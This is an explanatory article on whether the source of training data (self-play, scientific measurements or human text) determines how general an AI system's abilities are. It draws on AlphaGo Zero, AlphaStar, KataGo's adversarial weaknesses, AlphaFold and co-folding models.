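# Whether Training-Data Sources Determine How General an AI System's Abilities Are

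## What the claim says and what would test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems today get most of their abilities from data rather than from handwritten rules. The data may come from games a system plays against itself, scientific measurements, text written by people, or automatic checks on the system's own answers. Some researchers hold that the source of the data matters more than the learning algorithm in deciding how general a system becomes, meaning how many different kinds of tasks it can do and how readily it learns new ones.

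A few well-known systems make the idea plausible. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained on games against itself, plays the board game Go better than any human and does nothing else. DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on protein structures that laboratories had measured, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A large language model learns mainly from human-written text, and it drafts letters, translates, writes software and answers questions about law or chemistry. The essay *There's no such thing as data* gives a reason to expect narrow systems everywhere. It argues that data are countless separate collections, each specific to one application. Telemetry from wind turbines is no use for planning a bus route, for example, and AlphaGo was not trained on chest X-rays. Human text seems to be an exception, or else a collection whose one application is very broad.

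The line between narrow and general systems is less clear than these examples suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt structure predictors to related work, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing cyclic peptides, though all of this work still involves molecules. It also says in passing that general-purpose systems can do many tasks because their developers train them on large and diverse datasets. How far the training data explains this range of abilities is in dispute.

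### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Training repeats the same step many times. The network produces an output from an input, a formula measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and the learning algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and η is a small step size.

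The *training signal* is the information the algorithm uses to change the weights. For a language model, it is the word that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the network is given "The capital of France is" and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the next word, "Paris". The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. AlphaFold's signal is a measured structure, and AlphaGo Zero's includes the result of a finished game. All three systems adjust their weights in much the same way, which is one reason to look to the data to explain why some are more general than others.

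A *data source* is where the training signal comes from: self-play, scientific measurements, human text, human ratings or automatic checks. A source is broader than a dataset. Two collections of web pages, one carefully filtered and one not, are different datasets from the same source. Writers on this subject often confuse the two, but evidence that a better dataset helps does not show that the kind of source matters.

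Language models learn in phases. In *pretraining*, the first and largest phase, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, as in the "Paris" example. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. Given a question, it may respond with four more questions, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned to continue. Later phases often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. For example, a model might write ten versions of a sorting routine, and training would favour the versions that work. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether an answer is right, such as a unit test that runs the routine on lists whose correct order is already known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these later phases and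 from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

What a system can do with new material depends on its *training distribution*, which is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind appeared. Current models, for example, do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. *Transfer* occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, for example if extra training on computer code makes a model better at logic puzzles. Any argument that a source produces general ability has to rely on transfer, unless the source already covers every task of interest.

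### Breadth, and efficiency in learning

The word "general" can refer to breadth or learning efficiency, and a system may have one without the other. Breadth is the number of dissimilar tasks a system has already mastered, while learning efficiency is how little it needs in order to master another. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traced this distinction to the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI fits breadth, because it concerned machines performing tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. John McCarthy's conception, in a later paraphrase, fits learning efficiency, because it concerned tasks that machines have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet reserved the word "intelligence" for this kind of efficiency and proposed measuring it relative to the knowledge designers had built in, the system's experience, and the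 difficulty of getting from that experience to the new task.

He argued that more data can increase a system's skill without increasing this efficiency. His example is a lookup table that stores each situation in its data with the right action and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough examples, the table can play any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data. But its ability to generalise never grows, because the rule for what counts as "near" stays fixed. He saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

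The table is an imperfect model of a neural network because a network forms its own features during training. In an image model, for example, the early layers may pick out edges and later ones whole faces. More varied data can therefore change what the network treats as similar, which cannot happen in the table. Chollet thought in 2019 that the evidence showed deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) to be much like the table, but he left open that methods derived from deep learning might later generalise more strongly. The claim about data sources could therefore be true of breadth and false of learning efficiency, so the two need separate tests.

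Much of the disagreement concerns *interpolation*, which loosely means answering by blending known examples. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) describes it as asking what lies between the examples already seen, such as a new kind of music between two existing genres. Extrapolation asks what lies beyond them, such as a parody that exaggerates Oscar Wilde's style. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) relies on a strict geometrical definition that sorts cases quite differently. Ord notes that models perform best on inputs that look as though they were chosen by the same process as the training data. If a dataset is vast enough, a large share of what people ask for may fit that description, and a system could achieve great breadth by blending alone. It is hard to tell from an output alone whether it is a blend. A story that looks original,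 for example, looks less so when the reader learns that its creator had hundreds of similar ones to hand.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that data decide generality do not all mean the same thing, and evidence against one version may leave another untouched.

The strongest version of the claim, called the *source-alone claim* here, is that the source of the training data determines how general a system's abilities are, and nothing else matters. *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023) bluntly states a similar view, based on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Jbetker found that different image generator designs produced the same images when trained on the same data for long enough. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture (the layout of the network) and training settings are only ways to deliver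 computation efficiently. His post reports experience and offers no measurements. It also limits the convergence to models "with enough weights and training time", which makes computing power a second cause. Design imposes some limits whatever the data. AlphaGo Zero can output only Go moves and an estimate of who will win, so no training set could have taught it to write a sentence. A defender can reply that its designers chose those outputs to suit the source, but the source would then have acted through the design, so the claim that nothing else matters is too strong.

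The more careful *ceiling claim* is that the source sets an upper limit on generality, while the algorithm and computing power determine how close a system comes to that limit. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* argues for such a limit from a single comparison. Researchers spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. The article treats this result as a hint that there is only so much to learn from a given dataset.

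The inference is weaker than it looks, since two methods may stop at the same level because the data run out or because the methods share a weakness. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) also found in *LLMs on the Line* that transformers and a rival design called Mamba behave alike when they learn from the same text. They suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, the built-in preferences by which a learner chooses among patterns that fit its data equally well. If so, a learner with different preferences might get further on the same text. A limit shared by today's methods is useful for model builders to know about, but it doesn't establish a limit on what any method could learn.

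The weakest version, the *one-cause claim*, is that the source of training data is one influence on generality, alongside computing power, architecture and objective (the quantity that training tries to improve). Few people would deny this, so the more interesting question is how much each influence contributes. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts both better algorithms and better data as software progress if they reduce the computation needed for a given capability. It suggests that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is something of a misnomer. The blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and credits data with a large fraction of that progress, "but certainly not all". Its main exception is the move to reinforcement learning with verifiers, though it says that this too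 depends vitally on the datasets.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that trained small language models on different combinations of model recipes and public text collections representative of the years 2019 to 2025. It measured how much newer text and newer recipes each reduced the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At the largest scale tested, newer text reduced it by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, with a simple sum of a data effect and a model effect accounting for 88% of the variation in scores.

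These figures favour data, but with caveats. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and the experimenters think better recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that would not show up in a small experiment. Most of the text collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, so the 12-fold saving reflects better selection within one source. It does not show what would happen if a developer replaced human text with self-play or measurements.

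### What each kind of evidence can show

AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play can produce superhuman skill at Go, given the rest of its design. It cannot show that self-play made the program narrow, because the program also differs from a language model in its objective, network and outputs. A single case is stronger evidence when it is a counterexample, because one broad system trained on a supposedly narrow source would refute the claim that the source alone determines how general a system is.

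Historical comparisons cover more cases but show only correlation. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short online essay, compares the dates of six celebrated advances with the dates of the algorithms and datasets behind them. On average, the algorithms were about eighteen years old at the time of the advance, and the datasets were less than three. This fits the view that a lack of data had held the field back. But computers also became far faster between the algorithms and the advances, and researchers may build datasets for problems that already look close to being solved.

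To show that training data causes a difference in ability, an experiment has to change the data and keep everything else the same. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) did this for CLIP, a family of image-recognition models that learn from web images and their accompanying text. CLIP models lost unusually little accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. Most models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly gathered version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP lost 6. There were five possible explanations: the number of training images, the mix of those images, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function used in training.

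The researchers needed a measure that did not simply reward higher accuracy overall. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the unfamiliar test from its accuracy on the familiar one, and counted only the excess:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unfamiliar test − β(accuracy on the familiar test)

They then recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs to train one model on labels and another on captions with the same pictures. A more diverse mix of images improved robustness, while captions alone did not, and the other candidate causes contributed little or nothing. Language had helped indirectly, because developers using captions did not have to label a varied collection consistently. This is about as clear a demonstration as the subject offers, though recognising familiar objects in sketches or odd settings is a modest kind of generality.

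Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied the same logic to language models, using more than 6,000 saved versions from many training runs. They plotted each model's loss on general text (L₁) against its loss on test questions (L₂) and found that the points follow a curve of the form

L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model can reach with that training data, and K and κ set the curve's shape. A change of pretraining text moved the whole curve. A change of architecture moved it only slightly, and model size and training settings hardly at all. More computation still carries a model further along its curve towards lower loss, so the result contradicts the source-alone claim taken literally, and suits either of the weaker versions. Here too every collection consisted of human-written text, which leaves the comparison between kinds of source untouched.

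Experiments can test only existing algorithms, so theory is the natural support for a claim that training data put a ceiling on every possible method. A proof could, in principle, show that no algorithm could answer a given question from a certain kind of data. The weak point is the proof's assumptions, which must hold for real data and real networks before the proof applies to a working system.

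Tests of finished models show what those models can do now. Chollet argued that to measure more than stored skill, a test should use tasks unknown to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise add training data for those tasks or build in the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can spoil a test even when nobody intends it. Passing a fresh test shows that a model has an ability but not what caused it, because developers usually change the data, the training method and the amount of computation together from one version to the next.

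## Self-play: training data that a system makes for itself

In self-play, a system learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. People write the rules and the learning program but supply no examples of good play. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating thousands of human games, according to *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and random moves. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

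### How AlphaGo Zero makes its own labels

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a neural network that works with a search program. For a position s, the network outputs a list p of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs v, an estimate of the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

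The search looks ahead by trying moves on an internal copy of the board. Each trial, or simulation, follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. At each step it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average estimate for the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. The sum runs over every move b available in the position. At first the second term dominates, so the search favors moves to which the network gave a high probability. As the counts grow, Q matters more, and the search returns to moves with high average estimates. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the averages for the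 moves that led there.

After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the share of visits to each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own list does. Search greatly improves play even after training is finished. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

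In an invented example, Black is about to play move 21 and only three moves are worth considering. The network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its estimate of the result is v = 0.1, slightly in Black's favour. The search finds that C leads to a capture a few moves later. It runs 400 simulations on A, 160 on B and 1,040 on C, so π is (0.25, 0.10, 0.65). To keep the games varied, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random, so it picks this one in the proportions given by π. It then plays both sides to the end. Black wins, so the program stores the position as training data with π and the label z = +1.

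Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages large weights, with c set to 0.0001. In the example, the first two terms are 0.81 and 1.74. If training moved the outputs to v = 0.3 and p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), these terms would fall to 0.49 and 1.21. A single update changes the outputs far less than this, and it draws on 2,048 positions from recent games. But when a similar position comes up again, the search starts from a better guess, so its 1,600 simulations produce a better π for the network to learn from.

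After every 1,000 updates, the program also tests the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaces the old one in generating training games only if it wins more than 55% of these test games.

No human player supplies labels in this cycle, but human knowledge still enters through the design. The programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, a scoring procedure and a network shaped to fit the board. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change the game, which gives eight training examples for every position played.

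### Self-play compared with human games

Silver and colleagues compared the two sources by training a second network of the same design to predict human players' moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. After three days, this network picked the same move as professional players in 54.3% of positions from a separate collection of games. The self-play network matched the professionals in only 49.0% after three days, but it was a much stronger player and had overtaken the human-trained network within its first 24 hours. The self-play network also predicted the results of professional games with a smaller average squared error, 0.177 against 0.207, according to the paper's table (a sentence in the main text reverses the order).

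These results show that imitation can limit a program to the habits of the people it copies, but they don't isolate the effect of the data source. The self-play network learned from 4.9 million games, far more than the thousands of human games mentioned in DeepMind's announcement. Its labels also gave more information about each position, because the search looks ahead and assigns a probability to every move, while a human game record shows only the move chosen, good or bad. So some of the advantage came from the search algorithm and the amount of data.

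In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games with the same loss. Replacing AlphaGo's older layers with residual ones, which add each block's input to its output, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both outputs instead of two added about 600 more. Greater speed explained part of the second gain, but Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that the shared network had to learn features useful for both tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with jbetker's view that architecture only delivers computation efficiently, although the experiment measured skill at one game, not generality.

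A longer run produced 29 million games over 40 days. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and hand-designed features. In Go at least, a program could reach the highest level then known without human examples.

### One method, many specialists

DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the new version, AlphaZero. It dropped the assumption about rotations and reflections, since pawns move in only one direction, and used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess champion program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi champion Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses. It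 also beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

The researchers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. Training took 44 million games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go. The networks could not be swapped between games because their inputs and outputs have different shapes. For example, a chess position is entered as 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, and a Go position as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. The textbook *Learning to Play* also distinguishes a general method from a general player, noting that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. It adds that the network structure may contain some element of general learning, since one design learned all three games.

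AlphaZero does not show whether self-play has to produce narrow systems, because the researchers chose to train each network on only one game. Training a single network on several games would have better tested whether skill at one carries over to another.

AlphaZero also relied on its programmers for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program whose search uses a learned model of the game instead. The model has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third predicts good moves and the eventual result from a hidden state. The search can look ahead using only this model. Training compares the model's predictions,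 up to five steps ahead, with the search's recommendations and what happened in the game. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. Its median score across 57 Atari video games was 2,041% on a scale that puts human testers at 100%, and it beat the best earlier program in 42 of them. The Atari games have one player, so MuZero's data for them came from trial and error, with points as the reward, rather than from self-play. The same method learned from both board games and moving images without being told the rules, but like AlphaZero, it needed a separate training run for each game.

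### What self-play needs

Few activities outside games suit this kind of training. AlphaGo Zero's search requires the exact result of each possible move, which must come from written rules or an accurate simulator. MuZero's search needs neither, but its training still requires an environment that responds to every action. Its Atari results took 20 billion frames of play.

Each trial must also take little time and few resources. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours on thousands of specialised processors, or about 1,360 games a second. A robot that breaks things, or a medical treatment that takes months to show an effect, cannot supply experience at anything near that rate.

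Self-play requires a result that a computer can score without help. Under the rules people use for Go, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their territorial boundaries. DeepMind instead trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a definite score for any final position.

Finally, the opponent should be neither too weak nor too strong. If the learner loses every game, the results give little information about which moves were better. Self-play is convenient because a copy of the learner is an even match for it at every stage.

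Silver and Hassabis suggested that similar techniques might apply to protein folding. AlphaFold relied on laboratory measurements instead, because protein folding involves no opponent and a computer has no simple way of scoring a proposed shape without knowing the true one.

Self-play alone did badly at StarCraft II, even though the game has a simulator and a clear winner and DeepMind could run thousands of matches at the same time. In this video game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimated in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that their program, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Random exploration rarely finds a good new strategy among so many actions. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units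 will lose if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so reinforcement learning steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to use them.

AlphaStar used human play to get past this problem. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During later reinforcement learning, it was sometimes rewarded for following build orders taken from human games, and it was penalised for straying too far from human behaviour. DeepMind (2019) confirmed that the later training began only with agents that had learned by imitation.

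Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the recordings mattered in a smaller experiment, with one map and a single match-up. An agent with no human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning with every use of human data reached 1,540. The experiment shows that the method that worked for Go can fail badly when good strategies are hard to find by chance. More computation or a better way of exploring might have helped the agent without human data, so the result does not rule out mastering StarCraft through self-play.

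In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A, so a learner that plays only against a single copy of itself can also go round in circles, forgetting how to beat opponents it once defeated. DeepMind therefore built a league of current agents, saved earlier versions and "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses in the others. A learner with probability x of beating an opponent usually met that opponent with a frequency proportional to (1 − x) raised to a power, which favours the hardest opponents. Exploiters and struggling agents could use x(1 − x) instead, which is highest when the two are evenly matched.

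Imitating recorded human games was enough to place AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and the full system finished above 99.8%. But AlphaStar can only play StarCraft. The recordings made it more skilled but not more general, presumably because they too covered only one game. Evidently, training data can come from humans and still lack the breadth of ordinary text.

### Weaknesses that self-play misses

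Playing millions of games against itself can expose a program's flaws, since each flaw gives its opponent a way to win. In mathematical theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this holds in practice for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

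Researchers trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, and its search used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. KataGo had seemed firmly in control of a large area, but a few of the adversary's stones were still there, so KataGo received no points for the area under Tromp–Taylor scoring.

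To check whether this was only a quirk of the scoring rules, the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, then trained another adversary. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the group. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

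Human amateurs can beat both adversaries, so neither is better than KataGo at Go overall. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs. The passing rule stopped the first attack, but versions of KataGo trained specifically to defend against the second still had the weakness behind it.

A likely reason is that self-play mostly corrects the mistakes that its own games expose. If strong players rarely build such rings, a program may see few examples of how to defend them. But missing examples may not fully explain the weakness, because it persisted after KataGo was trained against the attack. The network's design might make large rings hard to judge, or the extra training might have covered too few variations of the attack. KataGo's superhuman skill did not extend to every position in Go.

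### Many generated tasks, and language models

Training on one game produces a specialist, but a single network can also be trained on many games. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates landscapes, objects and goals. Agents trained on these games could attempt new ones that the researchers had held back, including forms of hide-and-seek. AdA, a 2023 successor, used memory to improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar task without changing its weights. This is closer to efficient learning than anything AlphaZero did, and it came from simulated experience rather than human examples.

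The simulator still limited the breadth. Every XLand task used the same simulated physics and kinds of movement, so an agent could learn to search, carry and cooperate but could not learn law or chemistry. People also had to design the space of possible tasks. XLand therefore suggests that the range of experience matters more than whether a human produced it, at least within one simulator.

Language models offer a different route because they can already handle many kinds of tasks before self-play begins. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play two-player, zero-sum text games against themselves. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the result of each game again provides a reward without human labels. The paper reports that this training improved reasoning well beyond the games in several model designs. Training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept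 producing gains, which fits the earlier point about evenly matched opponents.

In Absolute Zero, also from 2025, a language model set tasks for itself instead of playing against an opponent. It wrote short programming problems and tried to solve them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model improved at mathematics as well as programming, although this phase of training contained no mathematics problems written by people. The method closely resembles training with verifiers because the answers are checked automatically.

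Both results look like the transfer that AlphaZero lacked, but AlphaZero's networks started with random weights, whereas these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, including explanations of mathematics, code and games. Self-play may have taught them new ways to reason, or made them more reliable at using methods they had already learned. Training from random weights would separate the two possibilities in principle, but such a model would start out unable to read the rules of a text game or write a legal move.

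## Scientific databases: training data from measurements

Where self-play does not apply, measurements can supply the training signal. The best-known example is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape takes months to years of laboratory work per protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

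Scientists deposit these results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Each entry lists the atoms that the experiment located, with each atom's element, the amino acid it belongs to and its three coordinates in ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The entry also gives the protein's sequence, the experimental method and some measures of quality. When DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, laboratories had solved the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, after decades of effort, solved structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

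### What related sequences reveal

AlphaFold 2 also relies on the far larger record of protein sequences. For each protein, search programs collect related sequences, many from other species, and line them up so that each column shows the amino acids found at one position.

Suppose that position 20 in a chain carries a positive charge and position 90 a negative charge, and that their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 20 negative may ruin the shape unless position 90 becomes positive. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, which suggests that they touch, although they are 70 places apart in the chain.

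One of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches contains 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. Jumper and colleagues tested how much these data matter by running the same trained models with fewer sequences available. On a 100-point scale, removing either of two large collections lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, while removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. It also dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 added little.

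### From sequences to coordinates

The network keeps two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which stores what the network has computed about how the two are arranged in space. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, repeatedly updates each table using the other. It also compares positions in groups of three, because their distances must be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be 20 Å from C.

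A structure module then produces the coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point and facing the same way, then shifts and rotates them into place. Small networks set the angles of the side chains and estimate how accurate each part of the prediction is. The whole network then runs three more times, each time with its previous output as an extra input.

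In training, the main loss compares the prediction with the measured structure:

loss = average over all k and i of min(d(k, i), c)

Here d(k, i) is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i when the two structures overlap exactly at amino acid k, and c is a cap on the penalty for any one atom. Because the comparison repeats for every amino acid, the network has to predict the structure around each one correctly as well as the overall shape. Another loss used the sequences. The training program hid or altered some of the aligned amino acids and the network had to restore them, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words.

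Jumper and colleagues then added training data generated by the network itself. A first version, trained on laboratory structures, predicted shapes for 355,993 more sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. They trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. They cropped the proteins and thinned out the alignments, so the new network could not easily reproduce the earlier predictions. This improved accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone already gave good results. AlphaZero also learned from targets that its own network had helped to produce, but the result of each game corrected them. AlphaFold 2 had no such check on its predicted structures, so any correction had to come from the laboratory data.

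In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Across 87 protein domains, or compact sections of proteins, its median error for the backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. On 3,144 later structures that shared no more than 40% of their sequence with any training example, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 Å.

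### Why the database was large enough

A collection of 100,000 structures is tiny compared with the text used to train a language model. It was enough for AlphaFold 2 partly because the system performs a single, well-defined task, and partly because protein structures are highly regular. The same forces act on every protein, and related proteins usually keep similar shapes even after their sequences have diverged.

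The design of the network also helped. Jumper and colleagues built in assumptions from physics and geometry, which they credit with letting the network learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. When they removed parts of the design, they found that several mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. So even in protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 is evidence against the claim that the source of training data alone determines a system's abilities.

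Weather forecasting also involves a single question and strong physical regularities, but its record is much larger. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the state of the atmosphere from 1940 onwards. It combines old observations with a physics-based forecasting model, which fills in the places and times that no instrument covered. DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, takes the recorded weather at two moments six hours apart and predicts the weather six hours after the second. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the record. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model repeats this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input. Nobody has to label the data, because the record already contains the later weather that the model is trained to predict.

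### Learned physics, or resemblance to known cases?

AlphaFold's accuracy has at least two possible explanations. It may have learned something about the forces that shape molecules, in which case it should work on unfamiliar molecules. Or it may find the known structures that best match a new protein and adapt them.

Proteins that switch between two quite different shapes can be used to test whether AlphaFold learned how proteins fold or memorized their structures. For example, one end of RfaH, a bacterial protein, is a bundle of helices until RfaH binds to its partners, when it refolds into sheets. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a network that had learned the energies of folding should predict both shapes. They chose 92 such proteins whose two shapes were both in the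 PDB before DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold 2 they used. More than 280,000 predictions from several versions and sampling methods produced both shapes for 32 of the proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicted both shapes for 7.

About 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins outside the training data produced one success. The sample is small and uneven, since five of the seven are distant relatives of RfaH and another is not known to switch. The researchers found a more direct sign of memorisation when they gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of RfaH's switching end, with no related sequences to compare. All 25 predictions were helical, as this end is in the PDB structure of the whole protein, but in the laboratory the isolated piece folds into sheets.

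The failure to find two shapes may be due as much to the training objective as to the data. Jumper and colleagues described AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which usually means one answer per protein. Better sampling can also help. Chakravarty and colleagues noted that AFSample2, a newer method, had found a shape that all of their own methods missed. A cleaner test of the data's role is to withhold some of it and retrain. Other researchers have done this with weather models by leaving out strong storms. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used a version of AlphaFold's network trained on fewer structures.

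### Changing the place where a molecule binds

AlphaFold 3 extended prediction to proteins joined to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It is a co-folding model, which means it predicts a protein and its partners together. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 Å of their measured positions on PoseBusters, a standard test, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

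Masters and colleagues then tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models would respond to changes that should stop a molecule from binding. They used CDK2, a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven amino acids touch the ATP. In one test, the researchers replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. In the last, they replaced each one with an amino acid very different in size and polarity.

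The models mostly kept ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes with its atoms overlapping those of the protein. CDK2 with ATP was in their training data, but three of the four models did the same with MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule, a complex that was not in that data. The researchers also made the three kinds of change to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

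To check their expectations, Masters and colleagues simulated the forces between the molecules. ATP had a 61% probability of being bound to the normal pocket, 42% to the glycine version, and 0% to the filled and reversed versions. Keeping ATP in the glycine version is therefore only weak evidence of an error, but keeping it in the other two is a clear failure. The models' output always includes ATP's coordinates, so they had to place it somewhere, but they could have placed it elsewhere on the surface.

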